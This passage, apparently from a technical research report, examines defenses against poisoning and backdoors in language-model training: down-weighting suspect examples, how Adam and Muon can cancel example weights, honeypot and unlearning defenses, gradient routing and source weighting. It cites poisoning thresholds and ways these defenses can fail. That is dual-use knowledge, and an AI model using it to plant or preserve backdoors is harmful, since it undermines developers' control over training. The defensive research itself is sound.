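| Weight | Increase in the poison count needed if steps simply add up | Increase if the exponent is 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.1 | 10-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 1/16 | 16-fold | 4.5-fold |

The exponent is uncertain. Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples in steps of ten, so one true threshold could lie anywhere from 10 to 20 and the other from 80 to 90. The increase between them could be 4-fold to 9-fold, giving an exponent from 0.5 to 0.79. Random variation between runs widens this range, but the increase was probably still less than 16-fold.

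This may be because a single step at a high learning rate can already fit an example, so making the step larger adds little. If so, the exponent should be closer to 1 at low learning rates, where no single step is large enough to fit an example. The experiment does not show whether this happens, since one exponent describes the whole range from 1 to 16.

The learning rate is also an imperfect substitute for the weight, because changing it affected the steps from clean examples as well as those from poisoned ones. Down-weighting the poison would shrink only the poisoned steps. If the clean examples were counteracting the backdoor, down-weighting could therefore protect the model more than the exponent of 0.54 implies.

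An adaptive optimizer may undo part of a small example weight, because the weight scales the gradient before the optimizer rescales it. The learning rate instead scales the finished update. OpenAI does not disclose which optimizer its service uses. The experiment also covered only one model, one behavior and one dataset size, and poisoned examples made up between 2% and 9% of the data at the two thresholds. Souly and colleagues saw the same trend when they varied the learning rate for Llama.

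The Llama runs with all the poison at the end and a falling learning rate came closer to giving only the poison a small weight, because most clean examples came earlier, when the rate was higher. Suppose a run had 10,000 examples, the last 200 were 100 poisoned examples and the 100 refusals accompanying them, and the rate fell linearly to zero. The average rate over those last 200 examples would be 1% of the starting rate. By simple arithmetic, the 100 poisoned examples would be equivalent to one example at the starting rate.

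This fits the weak effect of late poison in those runs and supports the idea that a very small weight can protect a model when too little training remains to make up for it. It does not show how small the weight has to be, because the learning rate changed from one poisoned example to the next, while a weight would stay the same.

The Pythia experiments fit less well, because implanting the backdoor took roughly the same number of poisoned batches at every stage of pretraining, even though the original learning rate was lower at later stages. Each batch contained 1,024 poisoned examples, so counting in batches could hide modest differences. The model also differed between stages, which could have offset the effect of the learning rate.

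*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) does not show whether a smaller weight stops a model from learning an example, because its training objective raises the loss on poisoned examples instead of lowering it. The attacker sets a separate weight for these examples, which controls how strongly the model moves away from them rather than how well it learns them.

A direct test would vary only the weight on the poisoned examples, keeping the examples themselves, the clean data and the learning rate fixed. Measuring the attack success rate after one pass through the data and again after many would show whether a small weight prevents the backdoor or only delays it. Comparing each weight with deleting a matching fraction of the poison would show whether the two have the same effect. The simple arithmetic depends on that equivalence, but the image experiments give reason to doubt it.

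## Can the optimizer undo a small weight?

The arithmetic for small weights applies to plain gradient descent, but adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the weighted gradients. If a parameter gets gradients only from down-weighted examples, Adam cancels the weight almost completely. If clean data also trains the parameter, the weight mostly keeps its effect. Most of a language model's parameters get gradients from both kinds of data, so experiments are needed to tell whether the cancellation helps a real backdoor.

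### How Adam sets the size of a step

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave every parameter two running averages. The first, m, averages its recent gradients, and the second, v, averages their squares. If g is the parameter's gradient on the current batch, one step of training is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggested 0.9 for β₁, 0.999 for β₂ and 0.00000001 for ε. Developers of large language models often lower β₂ to 0.95. Adam corrects both averages for having started at zero, but these formulas leave out the correction because it is negligible late in training.

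Suppose that a weight of w multiplies every gradient a parameter receives. Then m becomes w times as large, v becomes w² times as large, and the step is

η · wm / (w√v + ε) = η · m / (√v + ε/w)

As long as ε/w is much smaller than √v, the weight cancels and the parameter moves as far as it would at full weight.

### When only the poison trains a parameter

Consider a parameter whose gradient has been zero for thousands of steps, until one poisoned example gives it a gradient of wg. After k more steps, m is (1 − β₁)β₁ᵏ · wg and √v is √(1 − β₂) · (√β₂)ᵏ · wg. The factor wg cancels, and adding up all the steps gives a total movement of

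η · (1 − β₁) / [√(1 − β₂) · (1 − β₁/√β₂)]

With β₁ = 0.9, the parameter moves about 32 times the learning rate for β₂ = 0.999 and about 6 times for β₂ = 0.95, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. Only a weight of exactly 0 is certain to keep the parameter from moving.

About nine-tenths of the 32 learning rates of movement comes after the step that included the example, because m fades gradually. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) demonstrated this kind of delay in small language models. Copying only m from a model trained on biased data into a matching model trained on neutral data changed nothing at first, but the second model's parameters shifted during further training without biased data. Ordinary momentum, which averages gradients without rescaling them, caused the same delay.

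For such a parameter, down-weighting is much weaker than deletion. Ten poisoned examples that arrive far apart move it by about 320 learning rates in total, even at a weight of 0.1, whereas deleting nine of them reduces the total to about 32. If all ten arrive in one batch, they also move it by only about 32 learning rates, because Adam cancels the increase in gradient size too.

The cancellation works only while ε/w is small compared with √v. For a gradient of 0.00001 and β₂ = 0.999, the parameter moves by about 31 learning rates at full weight, 24 at a weight of 0.1, 8 at 0.01 and 1 at 0.001. Gradients this small are plausible in pretraining, where a step may average over millions of tokens and a rare token may appear only once among them.

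### When clean data trains it too

Now suppose that clean data gives the parameter a gradient at every step, with a typical size of s and a varying direction. These gradients keep v near s². The poisoned gradient's contributions to m add up to wg over the following steps, so it moves the parameter by about

η · wg / √(s² + (1 − β₂)w²g²)

If s is zero, w cancels and the movement is again about 32 learning rates. If s is large, the movement is close to η · wg/s, which is proportional to the weight, as in plain gradient descent. This illustration uses β₂ = 0.999 and ignores ε:

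| Weight on the poison | Learning rates moved with no clean gradients | With a poisoned gradient 100 times the clean ones | With a poisoned gradient equal to the clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 30 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle case, a weight of 0.1 cuts the movement to only about a third. Most shared parameters are probably closer to the last case. If a batch holds 99 clean examples and one poisoned example, and their gradients are similar in size but random in direction, the poisoned example contributes about a tenth as much to the average as the clean examples combined.

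### Embeddings and shared weights

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers stored as one row of a table. A row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the batch, so the row of a very rare token is closest to the isolated case. Attention weights combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward weights then process each position. Both are used for nearly every token, so they are closest to the shared case. A feed-forward unit that is active almost exclusively on triggered inputs could fall in between.

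Few embedding rows are likely to be isolated in pretraining. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined which rows changed between saved versions of small Pythia models and found that most of the vocabulary had already appeared in the first batch. Small fine-tuning batches leave more rows untouched, but many developers fine-tune with LoRA adapters on only the attention and feed-forward weights, so the embedding table stays fixed. A trigger phrase made of ordinary words also has no embedding row of its own.

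Moving one row may not be enough to implant a backdoor either. It could make the trigger resemble an input that already produces the unwanted behavior, but teaching the model a new behavior probably requires changing the shared weights.

Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use the same table to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. Every prediction scores every token in the vocabulary, and training lowers the scores of those that did not come next. A rare token's row therefore gets a gradient at every step, though a very small one if the model already considers the token unlikely. Even a small gradient from clean examples raises v above zero, so the weight on a poisoned example regains some of its effect.

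Weight decay does less to restore the effect of a small example weight. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks each parameter directly instead of adding a penalty to its gradient, so the decay does not enter the running averages m and v. It also shrinks the poison's change and the rest of the row by the same factor. Tang and colleagues found that rows for tokens that never occurred became shorter during Pythia's pretraining but kept almost exactly the same direction. If a developer instead adds an L2 penalty to the loss, the penalty gives the row a gradient at every step, and the example's weight matters again.

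Clipping the batch gradient's length multiplies every parameter's gradient by the same factor. For an isolated parameter, this factor largely cancels, just as the weight does. For shared parameters, clipping can undo part of the down-weighting. Suppose one poisoned example dominates a batch, the batch's gradient has length 5 at full weight, and the cap is 1. Clipping shortens the gradient to length 1. At a weight of 0.2, the gradient would already have length 1, so reducing the weight from 1 to 0.2 changes nothing.

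### Rare words and rare facts

Researchers first studied this rescaling to explain why Adam trains language models much better than plain gradient descent. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them.

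One experiment tested whether rarity was the cause by adding about 10,000 new classes to a set of handwritten digits, with only five pictures in each. The new classes made up half of the data. Adam learned them, but gradient descent learned almost nothing about them, even when it used the whole dataset for every step. Giving rare classes a larger weight helped gradient descent.

Kunstner and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each class has its own parameter and the class's frequency π multiplies its gradient. In gradient descent with step size η, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηπ, so a small π slows learning just as a small example weight does. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves every parameter by η regardless of the gradient's size, so π has no effect on its steps. But the model covers only the isolated case, in which no other class trains the same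 parameter, so the explanation does not carry over directly to parameters that clean data also trains.

Adam moves a parameter further per gradient when the gradients are rare. If the same gradient returns every T steps and nothing else trains the parameter, each occurrence moves it by about 32√(1 − β₂ᵀ) times the learning rate when β₂ = 0.999. This is about 10 times the learning rate when T is 100 and nearly 32 times when T is 10,000. Over 10,000 steps, a hundred occurrences therefore move the parameter only about 31 times as far as one does.

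Newer optimizers such as Muon may also undo a small weight in parameters that clean examples also update. Muon treats the gradient of a whole weight matrix as a sum of separate directions and gives them all the same step size. If a poisoned example's gradient were at right angles to the clean gradients, Muon would therefore cancel its down-weighting. In real training, clean gradients may well cover most directions, and then a down-weighted example would have little influence on any of them. Muon also usually approximates the equal step sizes with a few rounds of a faster calculation that can enlarge a very weak direction only by a limited amount.

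*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different optimizers learn rare facts. The researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. All the optimizers learned the facts about people who appeared often. For people who appeared rarely, plain gradient descent with momentum did poorly, Adam did better and Muon did much better. Most of Muon's advantage came from the feed-forward weights and the part of the attention weights that helps store facts.

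They also proved a result for a one-layer model that stores K facts with embeddings at right angles to each other. By the time Muon has raised the probability of the best-learned fact to 1 − δ, the probability of the worst-learned fact is at least about

1 − δ(1 + O(log K / K))

The second term in the parentheses vanishes as K grows, so Muon learns rare and common facts almost equally well, regardless of the embeddings. A simplified version of Adam also does so for some embeddings, but for others the worst-learned fact's probability falls toward zero as K grows. A fact's frequency multiplies its term in the loss, so the same proof applies to example weights that multiply the loss in the same way. However, the proof assumes that every fact contributes to every step, whereas a rare poisoned example appears in few batches.

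Developers who use Muon usually still train the embedding table with Adam, so a rare token's embedding would behave as in the isolated case. Muon might also cancel part of the down-weighting in the rest of the network.

### Plain gradient descent against AdamW

In some experiments, implanting a behavior seemed to require an adaptive optimizer. Clarke and colleagues tried to implant the German backdoor in Gemma with 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean number lists. The three runs with AdamW reached success rates of 88% to 98%, while all nine runs with plain gradient descent, at three learning rates, stayed at 0%.

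In Clarke and colleagues' bird-name experiment, plain gradient descent did not tie the 19th-century persona to the trigger. The persona appeared in 8.8% of answers with the trigger and 10.1% without it. With AdamW, it appeared in 16% to 80.5% of answers with the trigger and at most 5% without it. They caution that the plain gradient descent runs may have been too short, even though they matched the AdamW runs' training loss.

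Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, had reached a similar conclusion for subliminal learning without a trigger. They found that the student mostly learns a steering vector, a direction in its internal activity that pushes its answers toward the teacher's trait, and that the gradients point weakly but consistently along it. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, plain gradient descent reached a similarly low training loss but did not transfer the trait.

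They traced the failure to a small fraction of the LoRA parameters, whose large gradients dominated plain gradient descent. When they froze the tenth of the parameters that Adam would scale down the most and gave all the others the same scale, the student still acquired the trait. So Adam helped mainly by restraining a few parameters, which a fixed scale for each parameter could also do. But a fixed scale would not cancel an example weight, because a poisoned gradient multiplied by 0.1 would still produce a tenth of the step. Even if subliminal learning did need Adam, this would not be evidence that Adam can undo the small weight on a backdoor example.

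Later experiments show that plain gradient descent can transfer a trait if its learning rate is high enough. Tang and colleagues trained students with 160 million parameters to prefer dogs or lions. With LoRA, plain gradient descent transferred both preferences at least as strongly as AdamW, but its best learning rate was several hundred times higher. When they trained all the parameters, only plain gradient descent transferred the preferences. The students that acquired a preference became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

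Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, used learning rates of 0.3 to 1 for plain gradient descent on four larger models, compared with 0.0002 to 0.0009 for Adam. Clarke and colleagues tried rates no higher than 0.01, so their runs may well have failed because the rate was too low. However, the models and adapter settings differed, and a rate that works in one experiment need not work in another. Blank and colleagues mention other work in which tuned gradient descent succeeded, but they could not reproduce that result. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tunes the learning rate separately for each adapter size because the best rate depends on the size. A comparison of optimizers at a few fixed rates is therefore weak evidence that one of them cannot implant a behavior.

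All of these experiments gave the poisoned examples full weight. To find out whether Adam undoes down-weighting, researchers would have to tune the learning rates of Adam and plain gradient descent at full weight, then reduce the poisoned examples' weight under each. If the cancellation matters, the attack success rate should fall much less with Adam than with plain gradient descent. Repeating the Adam runs with the trigger's embeddings frozen would show whether those embeddings are responsible. Researchers could also record the sizes of the poisoned and clean gradients for each parameter during an ordinary run, to see how many parameters are close enough to the isolated case for the weight to cancel.

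## Do defenses that down-weight suspect examples work?

Defenses that down-weight suspect examples estimate how likely each example is to be poisoned, then convert that score into a training weight. In tests on classifiers, such defenses have cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to below 30%, usually with little loss of accuracy. But most of those that worked against backdoors gave suspect examples a weight of zero or less, so their results support removing or unlearning poison rather than training on it at a small positive weight. Most of the tests also poisoned 1% to 10% of the training data, thousands of times the share that can backdoor a language model in pretraining.

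### Poison that a model learns too easily

Recognizing a trigger is often easier than learning the task. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, used this difference to protect small language models such as BERT during fine-tuning. They attached a second, shallow classifier, called a honeypot, to the model's first layer. That layer contains enough information to recognize a trigger but not enough to judge, for instance, whether a film review is positive, so the honeypot quickly fits the poisoned examples and does badly on most clean ones.

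The honeypot's loss function strengthens this tendency. If p is the probability that a classifier gives to an example's label, the usual loss is −log p. The honeypot instead minimizes (1 − p^q)/q with q = 0.5, which multiplies each example's gradient by the square root of p. An example with a probability of 81% keeps 90% of its gradient, but one with a probability of 1% keeps only 10%, so training concentrates on the examples that the honeypot already classifies well.

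The suspicion score compares the honeypot with the main model:

W = honeypot's loss on the example / main model's average loss over recent steps

A low W means that the example is unusually easy for the honeypot. The general method allows graded weights, but Tang and colleagues used a cutoff. At each training step, examples with W below 0.1 get no weight and all others get full weight. In practice, this removes suspect examples, but which ones are removed can change during training.

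Tang and colleagues poisoned 5% of a set of short film reviews. Without the honeypot, four kinds of trigger had a success rate of 100%. With it, the rate fell to 7–8% for triggers made of inserted words or sentences, and to 21–23% for triggers based on style or grammar. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. In a separate test, they used the smallest number of poisoned examples that kept the success rate above 90% without the honeypot, and the honeypot still reduced it to about 8%.

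The result depends on the cutoff. For the inserted-word trigger, lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the attack success rate from 7% to 35%, while raising it to 0.4 reduced accuracy from 94% to 84%. A developer would notice the loss of accuracy but could not measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the same problem for defenses that delete data, where a strict threshold discards too much clean data and a lenient one leaves enough poison for the attack to work.

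Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, also relied on poison being easy to learn. They trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the images were poisoned, and saw the loss on those images drop much faster than the loss on clean ones. To widen the gap, they changed the loss for the first 20 of 100 epochs so that training pushed an example's loss back up whenever it fell below 0.5. They then isolated the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, all the isolated images were poisoned, compared with only 26% without the modified loss.

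After 60 epochs of ordinary training on all the data, the defense spent the last 20 epochs training the model to get the images isolated as suspect wrong, which amounts to giving them a negative weight. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Average accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%, but this comparison favors the defense because only the defended models trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images. When the data contained no poison, the defense lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 1.5 points on two other image sets.

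The isolated images included at most a tenth of the poisoned images. When Li and colleagues deleted them and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%, whereas unlearning them reduced it to 3%. All the poisoned images linked the same trigger to the same label, so unlearning a few of them also undid the effect of the others. Deleting the detected examples or giving them small positive weights cannot do this, because every undetected example keeps its full weight.

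### Defenses that start from trusted examples

A developer with a few examples known to be clean can compare the rest of the data with them. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, used ten trusted images per class. For each training image, they calculated a similarity q to the trusted images with the same label, based on the model's internal representation. The weight is 1 if q is above a cutoff τ. Otherwise it is

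w = 2(q − q_min)/(τ − q_min) − 1

where q_min is the lowest similarity in the dataset. The weight therefore rises from −1 for the least similar image to 1 at the cutoff, which Guo and colleagues set so that 90% of images got full weight. Once the model gets a negatively weighted image wrong, the weight becomes 0, so that the model doesn't keep unlearning it. A separate check skips images whose labels disagree with the labels that their similarity to the trusted images suggests.

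They tested three attacks on two image sets, with 5% or 0.3% of the images poisoned. Without the defense, the attacks succeeded 42% to 100% of the time. With the defense, every success rate was below 2%, and accuracy stayed above 90%, about the same as without it. The graded weights were not enough by themselves. Against one attack with 0.3% of the images poisoned, they flagged only 7% of the poisoned images, and the defense worked because the label check caught most of the others.

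With one trusted image per class instead of ten, the attack still failed, but the defense flagged 7% of clean images instead of 2%, and accuracy fell from 92% to 87%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the model unlearning clean images.

Ren and colleagues used trusted examples to learn the weights during training. At each step, their method gives example i a weight proportional to

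max(0, gᵢ · g_trusted)

where gᵢ is the example's gradient and g_trusted is the average gradient of the trusted examples. An example therefore gets weight only if a step on it would also lower the loss on the trusted set. Ren and colleagues ruled out negative weights because they usually make training unstable. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

"Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning" reports tests of its method on wrong labels, not backdoors. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong and 100 trusted images, the method raised accuracy from 59.5% to 86.7%. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the same trusted images reached 82.8%. In another test, with wrong labels spread evenly across classes, learned example weights reached 86.9% and random weights reached 86.1%, so most of the improvement did not come from identifying the wrong labels.

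The method might not stop a backdoor, because the trusted set doesn't contain the trigger. It should catch a poisoned example that contradicts the trusted ones, such as an ordinary picture of a dog labeled "cat". But if a poisoned text is normal apart from the trigger and the behavior, the product of the gradients may be close to zero, and its sign may depend mostly on chance. The same is true of a legitimate text on a subject the trusted set doesn't cover.

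| Defense | Share of bad examples | Attack success without defense | Attack success with defense | Change in accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, honeypot | 5% | 100% | 7% to 23% | 0.8 to 2 points lower |
| Li and colleagues, isolating and unlearning | 10% | 97.7% on average | 7.7% on average | 1.2 points higher |
| Guo and colleagues, similarity to trusted images | 5% and 0.3% | 42% to 100% | Below 2% | Little change |
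| Ren and colleagues, learned weights | 40% (wrong labels) | Not tested | Not tested | 19 to 27 points higher |

### Why a small share is harder to detect

Detectors that work well when poison makes up a larger share of the data can fail when the share is small. Guo and colleagues ran several older defenses on the same attacks. When the poison share on CIFAR-10 fell from 5% to 0.3%, the portion of poison caught by the method of isolating low-loss images fell from 95% to 2% for one attack and from 93% to 1% for another. Their explanation is that when the backdoor is weak, the model fits the clean images first, so a low loss early in training no longer indicates poison.

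Li and colleagues had reported that, with 1% of the data poisoned, their method reduced the success rates of six attacks from 54–100% to at most 13%. The method may therefore stop working somewhere between 1% and 0.3%, but the settings also differed, since Guo and colleagues isolated 5% of the images after 10 epochs and Li and colleagues isolated 1% after 20. With 0.3% poisoned, a newer defense that Guo and colleagues tested found all the poison from one attack on CIFAR-10 but none of it on the other image set, so success on one dataset is weak evidence about another.

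In CIFAR-10, 0.3% is only 150 images, fewer than the 250 documents that implanted a backdoor in pretraining. The test therefore used a realistic number of poisoned examples for pretraining, but their share of the data was about 2,000 times too high. The share matters because a detector's precision depends on it, even though a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

For one attack on CIFAR-10, the full prototype-guided defense flagged 93% of poisoned images and 3% of clean ones at both shares. As an illustration, suppose that a detector for pretraining documents had the same error rates:

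| Poison share | Share of flagged examples that are poisoned | Clean examples flagged for each poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 0.3% | 9% | 11 |
| 0.00016% | 0.005% | about 20,000 |

Dilution barely weakens many backdoors, but it makes the poisoned examples much harder to pick out. This is a particular problem for defenses that give suspect examples negative weights so that the model unlearns them. Unlearning works well when most of the isolated examples are poisoned, as they were in the experiments by Li and colleagues. If poisoned documents were as rare as they might be in pretraining data, the model would unlearn about 20,000 clean documents for every poisoned one.

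A developer who already has a triggered input can search more narrowly. Hammoudeh and Lowd looked for training examples with an unusually strong influence on one suspicious prediction. Standard influence scores tend to miss poisoned examples because the scores depend on the size of an example's gradient, which is small once the model fits the example. Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected for this by rescaling the gradients. The best of their rescaled scores often found all the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones. But the method needs a trained model and a set of inputs that includes at least one target of the attack, so it is better suited to investigating a suspected backdoor than to choosing weights before training.

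The low share also makes high recall, the fraction of poisoned examples that a detector finds, more important. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* warns that filters would need nearly perfect recall, because a few missed documents may be enough to implant the behavior. Its more effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect.

### How small does the weight have to be?

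Suppose an attacker places 1,000 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus, a detector finds 900 of them, and a backdoor needs the equivalent of 250 documents at full weight. If the developer removes the 900, the attack fails because only 100 remain.

If the developer instead gives the 900 flagged documents a weight of 0.1, the outcome depends on how much each one still counts. If a document's effect is proportional to its weight, they count as 90 full-weight documents. With the 100 that the detector missed, the total is 190, and the attack still fails. But the fine-tuning runs at different learning rates suggested that a document with weight w might count as w^0.54 of a full-weight document. In that case, the flagged documents count as about 260, the total is about 360, and the attack succeeds.

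This table shows the total for other levels of recall. All the figures are illustrations.

| Poison the detector finds | Total after removal | Total at weight 0.1 if weight acts like count | Total at weight 0.1 if the exponent is 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 280 | 431 |
| 90% | 100 | 190 | 360 |
| 99% | 10 | 109 | 296 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 288 |

With an exponent of 0.54, a weight of 0.1 would be unsafe even with a perfect detector. At 90% recall, the weight would have to be below about 0.036, compared with 0.17 if reducing the weight had the same effect as reducing the number of examples proportionally. As the exponent rises across its plausible range, from 0.5 to 0.79, the total at weight 0.1 falls from 385 to 246. So the defense could fail badly or barely succeed depending on the exponent, which no one seems to have measured directly.

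Using 250 documents as the threshold may also make the defense look stronger than it is, because the true minimum could be lower and 190 might be enough. Repeated passes through the data or an adaptive optimizer could also strengthen the effect of the down-weighted poison.

Random sampling would avoid the uncertainty about the exponent. Instead of multiplying the loss of each flagged document by 0.1, the developer could keep each one with a probability of 0.1 and train on it at full weight. About 90 of the 900 would remain, for a total of about 190 whatever the exponent is. But the model would never see most of the legitimate documents that the detector flagged by mistake.

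### What false alarms cost

Removing suspect examples has a drawback, because in practice filters also discard a lot of useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the target documents but removed over 8% of the training data. Only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, so more than 4% of the training data was lost by mistake. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, point out that automated filters for toxic language can also exclude valuable text from marginalized groups.

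Which clean examples a defense down-weights depends on how it scores suspicion. The honeypot and the method of isolating low-loss images flag examples that are unusually easy to learn. Many of the clean ones are probably typical and have close equivalents elsewhere in the data, so losing a few should do little harm. A score based on distance from trusted examples tends to flag unusual examples. Ten trusted images per class cannot represent every rare subtype, so a clean image of one may get a negative weight.

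Feldman's theorem shows that a model that fails to fit rare examples loses accuracy on long-tailed data, so these examples can matter more than their number suggests. Average accuracy can hide much of this loss. If a defense made a model fail on half the inputs of a group that makes up 1% of the test set, overall accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point. The accuracy figures for the four defenses don't show whether the losses fell mainly on rare subtypes.

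A down-weighted example can still teach the model something, which is the best reason to prefer a small weight to removal. How much it teaches depends on the same uncertain exponent. If a weight of 0.1 leaves poison with 29% of its effect, it may leave a rare but legitimate example with about 29% as well. If weight acts like count, both keep only 10%. The conditions that make down-weighting a stronger defense therefore also bring it closer to removing the clean data.

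Reducing the weight of legitimate and poisoned examples equally may still impair learning of the legitimate ones more, because a rare fact may have only one document to support it, while poisoned documents reinforce each other. A developer could test this by giving the same reduced weight to planted poison and to planted facts that appear only once, then measuring how much of each the model learns.

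### Steering suspect text into parameters that can be deleted

A developer can also train on suspect text at full weight but restrict which parameters it changes. Cloud and colleagues call this gradient routing. A mask blocks or shrinks the gradients from particular examples in particular parts of the network. If suspect examples change only one part, the developer can delete that part after training.

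The ordinary formula gives each example one weight for the whole network, while routing in effect gives it a separate weight for each part. In the simplest case, a suspect example has a weight of 0 for the parameters the developer will keep and 1 for those the developer will delete. Using 0 for the kept parameters avoids the problem that small positive weights may only delay learning.

Routing might help even with poison that the detector misses. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and sent the gradients for the word "California" to a single dimension of its internal activity. That dimension also became associated with related words they had not routed, such as "Texas" and "Sacramento", an effect they call absorption. In another experiment, they used routing to remove a topic from a model trained on children's stories. When only part of the relevant text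 was labeled, routing worked better than deleting the labeled stories and training on the rest.

Shilov and colleagues refined the method in December 2025. Their version, selective gradient masking, treats three groups of text differently:

- Flagged text changes only the deletable parameters.
- Some of the text that the classifier confidently identifies as safe trains the model with the deletable parameters switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
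- All other text trains the whole network normally.

The researchers first trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each block of the network, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units for the flagged text, so that these parameters could be deleted later. When a few Spanish stories went unflagged, ordinary data filtering quickly became less effective at keeping Spanish out of the model. Selective masking lost its effect more slowly, but left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did. Gradient measurements showed that unflagged Spanish text mostly changed the deletable parameters, probably because those parameters already handled Spanish.

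In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Masking removed more biology than either of two filters for the same performance on other subjects, but training needed about 6% more computation. The knowledge also seemed to be absent rather than hidden, since the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject. A model trained with strict filtering needed as many, while one whose knowledge was suppressed after training needed 13 million.

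In the 1,000-document example, masking would leave the effect of the 100 missed documents in place, as removal does, but absorption might move part of that effect into the deletable parameters too. It is uncertain whether this would happen with a backdoor, because the experiments removed a language or a subject with a large amount of flagged text, and a few hundred documents may be too few to establish a part of the network that absorbs the effect of the missed ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a test with four specialized fields that together made up only 1% of the training data. Each field's share was still more than a thousand times that of the 250 poisoned documents in the largest pretraining run.

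Embeddings could be a weak point. Spanish contained many tokens that English did not, so in the language experiment Shilov and colleagues let flagged text change the embedding table, which they kept after training. A backdoor triggered by a rare token might leave part of its effect in that table. To prevent this, a developer would have to mask the embeddings as well.

Routing also has to begin before the model learns the unwanted behavior. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested masking on a model that had already finished pretraining. The mask kept new target data out of the original parameters but did not remove the knowledge they already contained. Additional training that moved this knowledge into removable parts modestly lowered a measure of what remained, from 68.4% to 64.3%.

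False alarms are still a problem because deleting the suspect parameters also deletes what the model learned from legitimate text in the flagged group. When poisoned text is as small a share of the data as it would be in pretraining, nearly all the flagged text could be legitimate. Unlike removing the text before training, this approach lets the developer postpone the decision and compare the model with and without those parameters. If deleting them harms the model too much, the developer can keep them, along with any backdoor they contain.

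### Weighting whole sources

A developer can also weight documents by source instead of judging each one, giving more weight to sources that outsiders cannot easily edit. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists preferring trusted sources and down-weighting anonymous web text among possible defenses, but does not test either.

Source weights avoid the problem of recall because a poisoned document gets a low weight even if it looks normal. If all 1,000 poisoned documents are on anonymous websites and the developer samples such text at a tenth of the normal rate, about 100 of them enter training. If the developer instead multiplies their loss by 0.1 and the exponent is 0.54, they have the same effect as about 288 full-weight documents, which is more than enough for the backdoor in the example. How the developer applies a source weight could therefore matter as much as its size.

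The attacker can respond by publishing ten times as many documents, and the defense offers no protection if the poison gets into a trusted source. Down-weighting a site also reduces the influence of every legitimate page on it. These pages may contain much of the rare information in the training data, such as instructions for obsolete equipment or accounts of small communities that no established publication covers.

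Routing can also use source labels. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* labeled whole datasets and used the labels to decide which modules each dataset could train. A developer could give anonymous web text its own module and switch that module off for agents with access to sensitive systems. This would limit a backdoor from that text to less risky uses without discarding the text, if the poison had not leaked into the shared parameters.

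*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* notes that current training recipes often follow the main pretraining run with a phase that gives high-quality data more weight, and that the effect of this phase on poison is unknown. If the high-quality data contained no poison, a backdoor could fade during this phase, though probably only slowly.

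## Can a cap on every example's influence guarantee protection?

Defenses that rely on a detector do not limit the influence of the examples it misses. A developer can instead limit the influence of every training example, whether or not it looks suspicious. The best-known method, differentially private training, comes with a mathematical guarantee, but at the strength Google chose for a real language model, it covers only a few poisoned examples. In experiments, the method has often protected models against more poisoned examples than it guarantees. Another method splits the data among many models that vote on each answer, and it can guarantee protection against hundreds of poisoned examples on easy tasks. Both methods also make it harder for models to learn from rare but legitimate examples.

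### Clipping and noise

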